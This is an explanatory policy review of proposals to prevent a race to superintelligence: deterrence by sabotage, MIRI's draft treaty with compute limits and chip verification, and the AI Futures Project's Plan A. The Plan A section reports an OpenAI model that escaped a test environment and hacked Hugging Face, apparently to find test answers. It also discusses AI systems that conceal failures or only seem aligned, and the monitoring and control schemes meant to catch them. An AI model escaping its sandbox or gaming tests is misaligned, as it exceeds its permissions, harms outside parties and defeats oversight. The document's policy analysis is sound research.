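Even perfect surveillance would not settle how much automation of AI research justifies sabotage. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that AI takes over research gradually, so a country could approach a recursion in steps too small to justify an attack. By February 2026, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote nearly all the code for the company's Claude models, although people still directed the work. It is hard to say which further step should trigger sabotage. MIRI also considers the plan to use threats to win inspections circular, because without inspections a country may not know when to carry out its threat.

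Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified how severe a cyberattack on its power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken the grid down. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also argue that poor visibility would make any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. The last point is fair, but it doesn't help a government decide whether what it has seen justifies an attack.

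A government that finds the project could corrupt a training run, damage the hardware, block chip supplies or, at the extreme, bomb the data centre. MIRI doubts that the milder methods would do more than delay the work. Developers save copies of the model as they train, so they can go back to one from before the sabotage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games that the MIRI author had seen, the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept going.

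Future projects may also be harder to hit. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that developers could train a model across many sites or put data centres underground. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that defending a project would divert a lot of its developer's time and effort from research. They also say MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. That makes the plan easier to justify, but only delaying superintelligence would achieve much less than the standoff implied by the plan's name.

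### Would the threat work without starting a war?

The country under threat must also believe that its rival would act, and that carrying on would leave it worse off than stopping. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt the second part, because a country that carries on and has its project destroyed loses much the same thing as one that halts. Carrying on at least offers some chance of success, so a determined government might as well keep going.

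Hendrycks and Khoja reply that defending a project is expensive, and that a country that ignored repeated warnings would show its hostile intentions, so others could justify stronger action. But this changes the kind of deterrence. MIRI distinguishes denial, which makes an act likely to fail, from punishment, which makes the country worse off even if the act succeeds. Denial is usually more stable. If sabotage only delays a project, MAIM must rely on punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are more likely to lead to war.

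Fear of retaliation could also make a threat to attack data centres hard to believe. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before attacking an American data centre. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja credit with protecting the power grid could therefore also protect data centres used in a race to superintelligence.

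Hendrycks and colleagues hope to limit the danger with an escalation ladder. A country would start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and then physical strikes, and threaten wider hostilities only if those failed. At each step the rival would have a chance to back down. Arnold describes how the conflict could escalate instead, because if each side thinks the other will attack as soon as it suspects a breakthrough, each has a reason to attack first.

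Hendrycks and Khoja accept that war is possible, but argue that an uncontrolled race would be worse. They also argue that norms can change quickly, since nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports part of their case, finding that both racing and deterrence increase the risk of escalation, but that deterrence gives researchers more time. It warns that deterrence would probably be temporary, because developers will need less hardware as chips and algorithms improve. It also warns that countries might build more power-seeking AI to police their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to last only until countries can move to a system with better verification.

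In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney splits the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability. He puts the chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it at about 70%. If it did, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage would delay American development by at least six months. If that happened too, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 39% if each were ten points higher and 15% if each were ten points lower. Even at 39%, MAIM would be a poor description of what will probably happen, though a threat with that chance of working could still influence a cautious government.

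RAND researchers have suggested less aggressive approaches. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself harder to harm with AI, whoever is ahead, without trying to win the race or slow it. A rival's breakthrough would then be less threatening, so there would be less reason to attack its data centres. MIRI would keep deterrence but apply it much earlier, to advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute. Both are easier to monitor than a model's abilities, but the threat would then prevent the development of advanced AI altogether.

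### Where the measures conflict

Protecting model weights poses a problem for supporters of MAIM. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would have to be secure enough to stop terrorists but open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage them. It is unclear whether anyone can maintain that level of security, especially since criminals can buy or copy tools that governments develop. Delaney accepts that supporters of MAIM should oppose the highest level of security for AI laboratories, while those who want America to win the race should want it to harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

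Efforts to stay competitive may also undermine deterrence. The reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article says the danger to a country comes from the gap between its AI and its rival's, rather than from the rival's abilities alone. Export controls and support for American chipmakers are meant to widen that gap. If they succeed, China will have more reason to sabotage American projects. The reply adds that stealing model weights is arguably a form of MAIM because it narrows the gap.

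Export controls also complicate cooperation with China. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that collaboration is the rational response to China's progress. China is less likely to welcome inspectors from a country that is trying to deny it chips and, as the Action Fund recommends, developing cyberweapons to use against its riskier AI projects. Rivals can still cooperate, as the United States and the Soviet Union did on nuclear safety. Location verification could later help both sides, because a treaty limiting AI would require knowing where the chips are.

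Restrictions could also reduce American influence elsewhere. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that if America focuses on protecting its technology, other countries will gradually catch up. It recommends promoting American AI abroad while keeping an edge at the frontier. The Future of Life Institute faces a similar difficulty because it asks Washington to control exports of advanced models while encouraging India to seek technology transfer in return for its language data. It also encourages India to lead work on AI safety within BRICS, a group that includes China and Russia. India could share safety methods with BRICS without passing on American models, but Washington might not trust it to do so.

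Some measures would also need the same officials. The Action Fund suggested that the US AI Safety Institute might focus on enforcing export controls. That could reduce chip smuggling, but unless the institute hired more staff, it would have fewer people to test the models American companies release.

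## Could a treaty prevent superintelligence from being built?

Threats of sabotage might delay a rival's AI project, but they would not assure either side that the other had stopped. A treaty could give that assurance if inspectors could check that both sides were keeping to its limits. Several campaign groups want such a treaty, and MIRI has written a full draft of one.

### The demand for a prohibition

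The Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports the project. The statement's page lists 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, no open letter about AI safety has had a broader group of signatories.

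The Statement is only one sentence long, which probably helped it attract support, but it leaves open who would decide that scientists agree, how much public support is enough, and how anyone would enforce the prohibition. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) presented it as a ban, whereas the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium "in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The wording is stricter than Russell's description because it also requires public consent, which a developer could not obtain by solving a technical problem, as it might with a safety requirement.

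The institute released a poll of Americans at the same time. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports that 64% of respondents did not want superintelligence developed until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone who did not choose the status quo, so 64% is the better measure of support for a prohibition.

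### Plans from ControlAI and PauseAI

ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases. Countries would first introduce laws and institutions meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. They would then set up international bodies so that rivalry between governments, or a rogue developer, could not undo those controls. In the last phase, researchers would work out how to measure intelligence and design powerful AI that people can control.

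In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), ControlAI's founder, Miotti, argues that the United States should prohibit superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement. Members of the agreement would respond to non-members with export controls, sanctions or cooperation between intelligence services.

PauseAI, a campaign group, wants a much lower limit. PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty for all United Nations members and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers could train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The last test would cover capable models that take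 little computation to train, but somebody would have to predict their abilities.

PauseAI sets no end date for its proposed pause and accepts that it should be permanent if alignment proves impossible. Its limit on training would stop companies from training replacements for many current products. Developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft.

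### Who would join MIRI's agreement, and who would run it

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty of 15 articles, with notes on the arms-control treaties they borrowed from. The United States and China would join first, because a halt by either alone would achieve little. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone else might catch up a couple of years into a pause by both countries.

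Other countries would have a practical reason to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while sales to non-members would normally be forbidden.

Under the draft treaty, members would promise not to build superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether a system meets that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

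An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips, review training and propose changes to the limits, subject to a veto by either country. In an emergency its director-general could change the limits at once, but only for 30 days without the Council's approval.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave the United States and China less control. In that draft, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has 15 members, ten of them elected, and makes most decisions by majority. The newer version is probably easier for the United States and China to accept, but harder for other countries to accept.

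Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear sites even though it is outside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### How much training the draft allows

| Type of training | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
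| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Prohibited |

For the middle band, a developer would hand over its code and give officials supervised access to its data. On-site inspectors would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list, and officials could halt the training if the model showed worrying abilities. The technical body could make exceptions for things like medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests. People could keep using existing models, including those well above the limit.

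A rule of thumb shows where a given model would fall. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, where a token is a word or part of a word in the training text. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about six times MIRI's upper limit and 630 times the level at which monitoring starts, but still below PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵. Under MIRI's limit, a developer could train a model this size on only about 2.4 trillion tokens, less than a sixth as many.

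MIRI would prefer to limit abilities directly, but developers know what a model can do only after they have trained it, when it may be too late. They can calculate beforehand how much compute training will use. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a legal article, also supports using compute, though as an imperfect way to identify models that need further scrutiny. The limit must be more accurate for an outright ban, since a badly placed one would either ban harmless models or allow a dangerous one.

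Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* admits that its limit is a gamble. The limit is low enough that a developer could reach it for about $1 million. The paper compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

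Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued, the model in the example would soon be legal:

| Years of progress | Operations for equal ability | Status under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 1 | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
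| 2 | 7.0 × 10²³ | Allowed with approval |
| 4 | 7.8 × 10²² | Allowed with approval |
| 6 | 8.6 × 10²¹ | No approval needed |

This model would not be dangerous by MIRI's standards, but the same arithmetic applies to larger ones. A system that would take 10²⁷ operations today would fit under the upper limit in a little over six years, and MIRI believes recent progress has been faster than the estimate. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, enough to bring the example model under the limit at once.

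Officials could keep lowering the limits, but they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. The draft allows groups of up to 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. If officials cut that allowance by two-thirds each year, it would fall to a fifth of one H100 after four years, roughly the power of a good home computer. The authors doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

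### Restrictions on research

The draft therefore also restricts research. Members would have to control or prohibit work that could make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same would apply to methods for training models across scattered computers, and to designing or making better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Medical, robotic and other specialised work could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

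To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Monitoring the technical staff of the top AI companies, whom Scher and colleagues put at about 5,000, seems more manageable than monitoring the wider field, since leading AI conferences attract about 70,000 people. Scher and colleagues also concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach unnoticed.

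Scientists have accepted limits on their research before. In 1975, at a conference in Asilomar, California, biologists agreed not to attempt certain dangerous experiments with DNA. Since 1946, American law has also restricted information about nuclear weapons from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. Courts have not settled whether that is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. AI research would be harder to restrict than either, because much of it is already public and has many harmless uses.

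Scher and colleagues agree that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that limiting compute alone would let AI advance through better algorithms. The table above supports this argument. A compute limit that has to last for decades needs some way to slow algorithmic progress, though one that only has to last a few years could work without this.

It is much less clear where the ban would begin. The earlier draft covered any improvement in the ability or efficiency of frontier models, and all approaches to AI other than machine learning. The current draft covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and leaves the details to a committee. This makes the ban narrower but harder to predict. For example, a researcher who found a way to run a hospital's language model on cheaper hardware could not be sure whether the ban applied.

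The ban would also have to cover research done by AI systems. The draft lets people run existing models because, as of August 2025, these did not clearly seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption soon looked outdated, since by early 2026 Anthropic's Claude Code was writing nearly all the code for the company's models. Scher and colleagues say that checking what a model is working on is much harder than checking whether someone is training a new one, and may become impossible.

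### Finding the chips

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every group of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Companies could keep their chips, but would need permission to move them and could destroy them only under supervision.

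Officials would track new chips from the factory onward. This is the easiest part, because Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for making them. China's growing chip industry is a partial exception.

Inspectors would then check what the chips are doing. They could measure power use, install cameras, or rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also replace the cables between chips with slower ones, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model. If inspectors could not tell what a chip was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Mechanisms built into the chips might eventually make most visits unnecessary, but the authors expect that developing secure ones will take two to five years.

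Hidden chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about one with 1,000. Under their assumptions about chip speed, 16 chips would take two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would take about 12 days, and in a year could perform about 3 × 10²⁵, above even PauseAI's limit. MIRI acknowledges that officials probably could not reliably detect groups as small as 16.

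The draft therefore relies partly on whistleblowers. Members would offer them and their families asylum, and non-disclosure agreements could not be used to silence them. A secret project large enough to matter would probably need many skilled people, any of whom might be frightened enough by what they were building to report it.

A member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the draft doesn't require a suspected country to abstain, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory. Under the earlier draft, a majority of 15 could have overruled them. A refusal would arouse suspicion, and both countries would still have their own spies and satellites, but the inspections would be weakest where most frontier AI development takes place.

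### What members could do to countries that refuse

If a country broke the rules, the Council could demand more monitoring, make it give up chips or call for sanctions. If a country or group was trying to build superintelligence, members would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed or there was no time for them, members could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre.

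These "protective actions" could be used against non-members as well. They would have to be necessary and proportionate, and stop once the threat was gone. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and could not use the action to take territory or change a government. Members would promise not to retaliate against an action that met these conditions.

A country could leave the treaty after a year's notice, but it would have to destroy its large groups of AI chips or hand them over, and the other members could still attack it if it began to build superintelligence. When Scher and colleagues included these terms, they had in mind North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and then tested a nuclear weapon.

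The proposal justifies force as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, and cites the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 as precedents. This stretches Article 51, which concerns armed attack, because a country training an AI model has not attacked anyone. The United States and its allies also invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Evidence about a hidden AI project could be just as uncertain, yet the draft lets a single member act on evidence it considers credible. The Council would review the action afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

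According to MIRI, the agreement would make war less likely, because countries that feared a rival's AI could use inspections and settle disputes before resorting to force. That is an advantage over deterrence without a treaty. Spelling out the threat of force could also prevent miscalculation. But the threat is believable mainly against weaker countries, since China and the United States would still fear nuclear retaliation from each other, whatever they had promised.

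### Would governments sign it?

In their paper, published at a conference in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still conceded that the political will for a treaty did not exist. Miotti also sees "minimal appetite in Washington for international cooperation". Scher and colleagues argue that leaders would act if they understood the danger, and that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them.

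Understanding the risk may not be enough to produce a treaty. A president could accept the 10% figure and still refuse to sign for fear that China would cheat. The United States would also give up more than China, because a common limit would erase its lead, as the authors acknowledge. Even people who support the Statement because they want superintelligence delayed may not want Chinese inspectors in American data centres.

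The paper's more practical proposal is to proceed in stages. The two governments could begin by promising not to use AI to attack each other's power grids, hospitals or elections, and by tracking chips at home. They could then set up secure lines between officials, exchange confidential lists of data centres and announce large training runs in advance. Binding limits would come after joint trials of the inspection methods. The early steps would be useful even if the full agreement never followed.

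The drawback is that a treaty could take too long to negotiate. The first treaty to reduce American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons took nine years of intermittent negotiation. If the compute needed for a given level of ability fell to a third of its previous level every year for nine years, it would fall by a factor of nearly 20,000, and the draft's limits would be useless long before anyone signed. MIRI suggests that a crisis or near miss could suddenly make governments willing to act. A finished draft would be valuable then, provided the crisis came before the chips and algorithms had spread too far to control.

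### Who would control the enforcers?

The agreement would let either of two governments veto any medium-sized training run in any member country, including one by a university or a competitor. The Council could also amend the agreement without the consent of other members, who could only make suggestions. A country such as India or France would have to accept rules that it had no vote on, or lose access to AI chips.

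Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but weaker for someone who thinks it is far off, because governments would gain the monitoring powers immediately. It also does not explain why only two countries should hold those powers. Scher and colleagues defend that choice as realistic, saying that the United States and China lead in AI and would not join an agreement that others could use against them.

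The earlier draft shows that a broader council is possible in theory. A compromise might keep the vetoes over inspections but give other members a vote on amendments, which would only slightly reduce the two leading countries' security.

### When would the halt end?

The agreement has no expiry date, and Scher and colleagues think the halt might have to last for decades. They suggest conditions for lifting it, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, broad agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. A single, internationally monitored project might then continue development. They leave the details to governments, which would hold a review conference every three years.

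These conditions are close to the Statement's demand for scientific consensus, and just as hard to apply. The restrictions could make them harder to meet, because alignment researchers would mostly have to work with old models and small new ones. Success with those might not convince anyone that the same methods would work on a far more capable system. The exceptions for safety tests would help only if officials used them generously. Supporters of a managed slowdown would instead let development continue gradually, over "maybe a decade or so", as one told Axios' *First look* (2026), partly to allow time to solve such problems.

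Scher and colleagues answer that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders could always end a long halt early. Their own rules would make ending it early difficult, because either country could refuse to relax the limits even after most scientists were satisfied, just as either could block an inspection. The other country would then have to wait, or withdraw and give up its chips. Scher and colleagues also foresee that leaders who suspect a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence first.

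## Could countries slow AI development together?

MIRI's draft treaty would halt frontier training and leave governments to decide when it could resume. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let development continue at a slower pace, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The AI Futures Project calls this the "least bad plan" it knows of.

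The non-profit is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast in which a race to superintelligence ends in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. Plan A has six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He explained the plan in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### Why the authors wrote a scenario

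The AI Futures Project thinks most AI policy proposals fail a test it calls "scenario scrutiny", which is to write a detailed, plausible story in which the proposal succeeds. A writer who has to say what happens each year may discover that two measures conflict, or that a rival would have good reason to cheat. While drafting Plan A, the authors often found that an idea they liked was inconsistent with another part of the plan and had to choose between them.

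The authors recommend the agreement in the story and intend its effects as predictions. Larsen (2026), one of the authors, writes in *Plan A*, a post about further work, that nobody has publicly tested a rival proposal this way in nearly as much depth.

Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the United States makes only good decisions in the scenario, while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart it when they have a reason to. The scenario therefore examines whether China would accept a deal and how it might cheat, but not whether an American president would propose one. The authors estimate a 5% to 20% chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

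Séb Krier, who works for an AI company and used to work for the British government, dislikes the scenario format. He argues that it isn't very hard to design a scenario that favours a particular outcome, and that the amount of detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that writing a coherent scenario was very difficult, but concedes that recommendations should have been separated more clearly from predictions. This difficulty suggests that writing a scenario exposes contradictions in a plan. It cannot show that the plan is likely to work, since a story can be free of contradictions and still be very improbable.

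### The deal, from 2029 to 2040

| Time in the scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2028 | AI is the most discussed issue in the American presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities in steps |
| Mid-2030s | They pause when AI matches the best human experts |
| 2040 | Companies build superintelligence |

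The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They trace existing chips through customer records and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each country can inspect the other's work. Other countries join over the next year or two. Each government still regulates its own companies, and there is no world regulator.

Data centres that serve customers would keep users' conversations private. Those used for research and training would publish their activity logs as the work happens, along with each model's design and training methods. The authors call this "total research transparency". They expect it to speed up safety research and make it harder for a company or a president to give an AI system secret loyalties. It would also expose cheating faster than periodic inspections, which might leave a company a month to do forbidden work between visits.

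Companies would not publish model weights, because removing a finished model's safeguards takes far less compute than using published code to train a new model. The authors also argue that training code and data reveal more than weights about whether a model has a hidden agenda. One reader of their response to Krier disagreed, because more of today's methods for examining a model require its weights than its training code or data. An author then acknowledged that most of the training data would be in a database that people could not fully audit without AI. Outsiders would therefore see much less of how a model learned its behaviour than "total" suggests.

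Under the plan, dozens of companies around the world catch up because the leading methods are public and the frontier moves slowly. This is meant to prevent a single group from controlling the only army of superintelligent systems, which could let it rule everyone else. Some people outside the project also like the emphasis on openness. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, Ajeya Cotra describes the plan as an arms control deal based on an old and simple idea, and suggests that publishing research could help people identify dangerous practices and stop them. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn welcomes AI safety researchers abandoning earlier calls for secrecy.

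The slowdown limits how capable AI becomes, but people can still make many copies of it. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% a year in 2032 and 2033. Governments then limit growth to roughly one doubling a year by capping compute and robots and selling permits for them. The revenue pays for a "citizens' dividend", which people need because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037.

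Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons not to go more slowly. International deals tend to collapse. The New START nuclear treaty was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. A longer slowdown would also give a secret project more time to succeed, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AI on a university's computers. These reasons apply even more strongly to MIRI's proposed halt, which might last for decades.

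### Checking for cheats

Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres, which countries could declare. Officials could trace 98.5% of existing chips, according to the plan's supplement on secret projects. Auditors would then install monitoring equipment in the licensed data centres and check that nobody had tampered with it. Kokotajlo estimates that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

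This equipment still needs development, but Alexander says it could be ready in one to two years. If governments agreed to pause training today, they would probably have to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a summary by a non-expert. Better equipment would let the data centres reopen and make an agreement less costly. Governments could usefully fund its development now, even if they doubt that an agreement will follow.

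A small undeclared share could still be a lot of chips. If the world had 10 million chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, for example:

1% of 10,000,000 = 100,000 undeclared chips

At 1.5%, the number would be 150,000 chips, slightly more than smugglers may have brought into China in 2024. At the chip speeds MIRI assumes, 100,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, 3,000 times MIRI's limit for a single training run. Plan A therefore tolerates a hidden project that MIRI's draft is meant to prevent.

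The authors expect declared projects to stay ahead because they would have much more compute. If the hidden stock stayed at 100,000 chips while the declared stock doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1% to about 0.03% in five years. But the declared projects would be holding back, while a hidden project could run as fast as its chips allowed. The time a hidden project would need to reach superintelligence therefore matters more than its share of chips, and the authors calculate that it would need more than a decade.

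To test this, they wrote a side story in which the Chinese Communist Party builds a secret AI project beneath a hydroelectric power station. They worked out how the project would get smuggled chips and electricity, and how fast its research would go. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reader asked whether such a project might discover a much more efficient, brain-like design. The reply was that sudden advances made with far less compute than frontier projects use seem to have been rare. That is reasonable evidence against such a discovery, but the deal would have to hold for ten years, and one such advance could be enough to break it.

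Kokotajlo also argues that fear of hidden projects is a poor reason to prefer a race. If 100,000 chips in a basement could produce superintelligence in two years, companies with far more compute could probably do it within months. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't show that Plan A would be safe. A government that accepted the argument might prefer to dismantle large stocks of chips.

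Chip smuggling could also prevent a deal from starting. Kokotajlo points out that the Chinese government may not know where all the smuggled chips are, so it could be unable to prove its good faith even if it wanted an agreement. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

### If the deal breaks down

Countries that slow AI development but keep building data centres could later race much faster. Kokotajlo gives the example of companies that are a year away from superintelligence in 2029. By 2033, with more chips and four more years of research, they might be only a month away.

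In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that this could make a failed deal worse than no deal. How much worse depends on how dangerous the race would be without a deal. If it already has a 99% chance of causing human extinction, speeding it up cannot add much risk. But if the chance is only 10%, and a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented a sudden acceleration, the extra chips could make the situation far more dangerous.

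The authors' solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed, each country could destroy the data centres that the other had built since signing it. They suggest two methods, which countries could combine:

- New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country.
- Each country would build its new data centres in a place its rival could easily seize. The United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Staff would probably destroy the chips before letting the other side have them.

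Both methods are less likely to start a war than the sabotage and missile strikes in Hendrycks and colleagues' deterrence plan, because neither country would need to attack the other's home territory. Krier finds the idea of data centres in Mongolia and Canada absurd and asks whether the rest of the world would just watch. Kokotajlo answers that if Canada refused, another country might accept in return for money, part-ownership or influence over AI. This is plausible for one or two small data centres, but harder to believe for a large part of the world's computing power, since the host would become an obvious target in any conflict.

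Destroying the new chips would only partly solve the problem Davidson raises. As he explains in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, companies would keep discovering and publishing new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to use. A country that left the deal could start using the banned algorithms almost at once. More companies and countries would also have the skill and equipment to join the race.

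The authors agree that nobody can erase an algorithm from people's memories. They hope fewer will be discovered, since a company that has to publish its discoveries has less reason to fund the research. They consider this weaker incentive an advantage, while Krier considers it a drawback. It might slow the build-up of dangerous methods but would not stop it, so their reply to Davidson is weak on software, though fairly good on chips.

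The threat to destroy a rival's chips could also become less credible over time. According to Kokotajlo, the economic cost of losing the new data centres would start high and keep rising. Countries would have a growing reason to keep the deal, but they would also be less willing to carry out the threat over a modest violation, because the rival would destroy their chips in return.

### Using the time to solve alignment

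Shortly before Kokotajlo's interview, an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Developers can fix a failure like this after they notice it. Kokotajlo worries more about systems that conceal their failures until it is too late to correct them. He thinks alignment would probably take more than a year and that even a decade might not be enough for human researchers working alone.

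The plan therefore uses AI to do much of the research, in stages:

1. Developers assume that their systems may be misaligned and concentrate on controlling them. AI systems trained by different companies monitor one another, while human and AI testers try to defeat the monitoring.
2. Researchers remove training tasks that reward cheating and study what happens inside the models. They keep models reasoning in readable text, even if other designs are more efficient. Eventually they produce AI that matches the best human experts and seems honest, although nobody can prove that it will always stay honest.
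3. Very large numbers of these systems work on alignment, perhaps thinking 100 times as fast as people.
4. They design AI whose good behaviour people can prove, or at least understand much better, and only then do companies go on to superintelligence.

Before superintelligence arrived, governments would also give aligned AI some control over decisions such as launching nuclear weapons, so that it could block a reckless leader. Human leaders would still make ordinary policy. People who accept the earlier stages could still reject this one, because if the AI turned out not to be aligned, it would have some control over nuclear weapons.

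The published alignment roadmap does not make full use of the time Plan A would provide. One author at the AI Futures Project explained that the roadmap assumes a faster scenario with much less time to prepare, and wished the team had thought more carefully about how to make AI good at philosophy. AI would need this skill to help decide what values later systems should have.

Kokotajlo says that people at MIRI expect a failure before the third stage, because officials would approve systems that only seemed aligned. He replies that Plan A allows the pause to continue until the problem is solved. This helps only if people know the problem is unsolved, and a deceptive system could convince them otherwise. An indefinite pause would also face the difficulties that led the authors to choose a decade, including hidden projects and fragile international deals.

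### Plans B, C, D and S

The paper compares Plan A with four other responses. In its scenarios for Plans B, C and D, attempts to negotiate fail because the United States will not let China check what American companies are doing.

| Plan | What the United States does | Main problem, according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| B | Uses its lead to add safeguards, and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | Conflict with China, with too little time for safety |
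| C | Slows down by a few months at most, to stay ahead of China | Only modest safeguards are possible |
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can | People lose control of AI, or a few people gain extreme power |
| S | Agrees with other countries to stop developing new AI | A later president could abandon the agreement before researchers had solved the problems |

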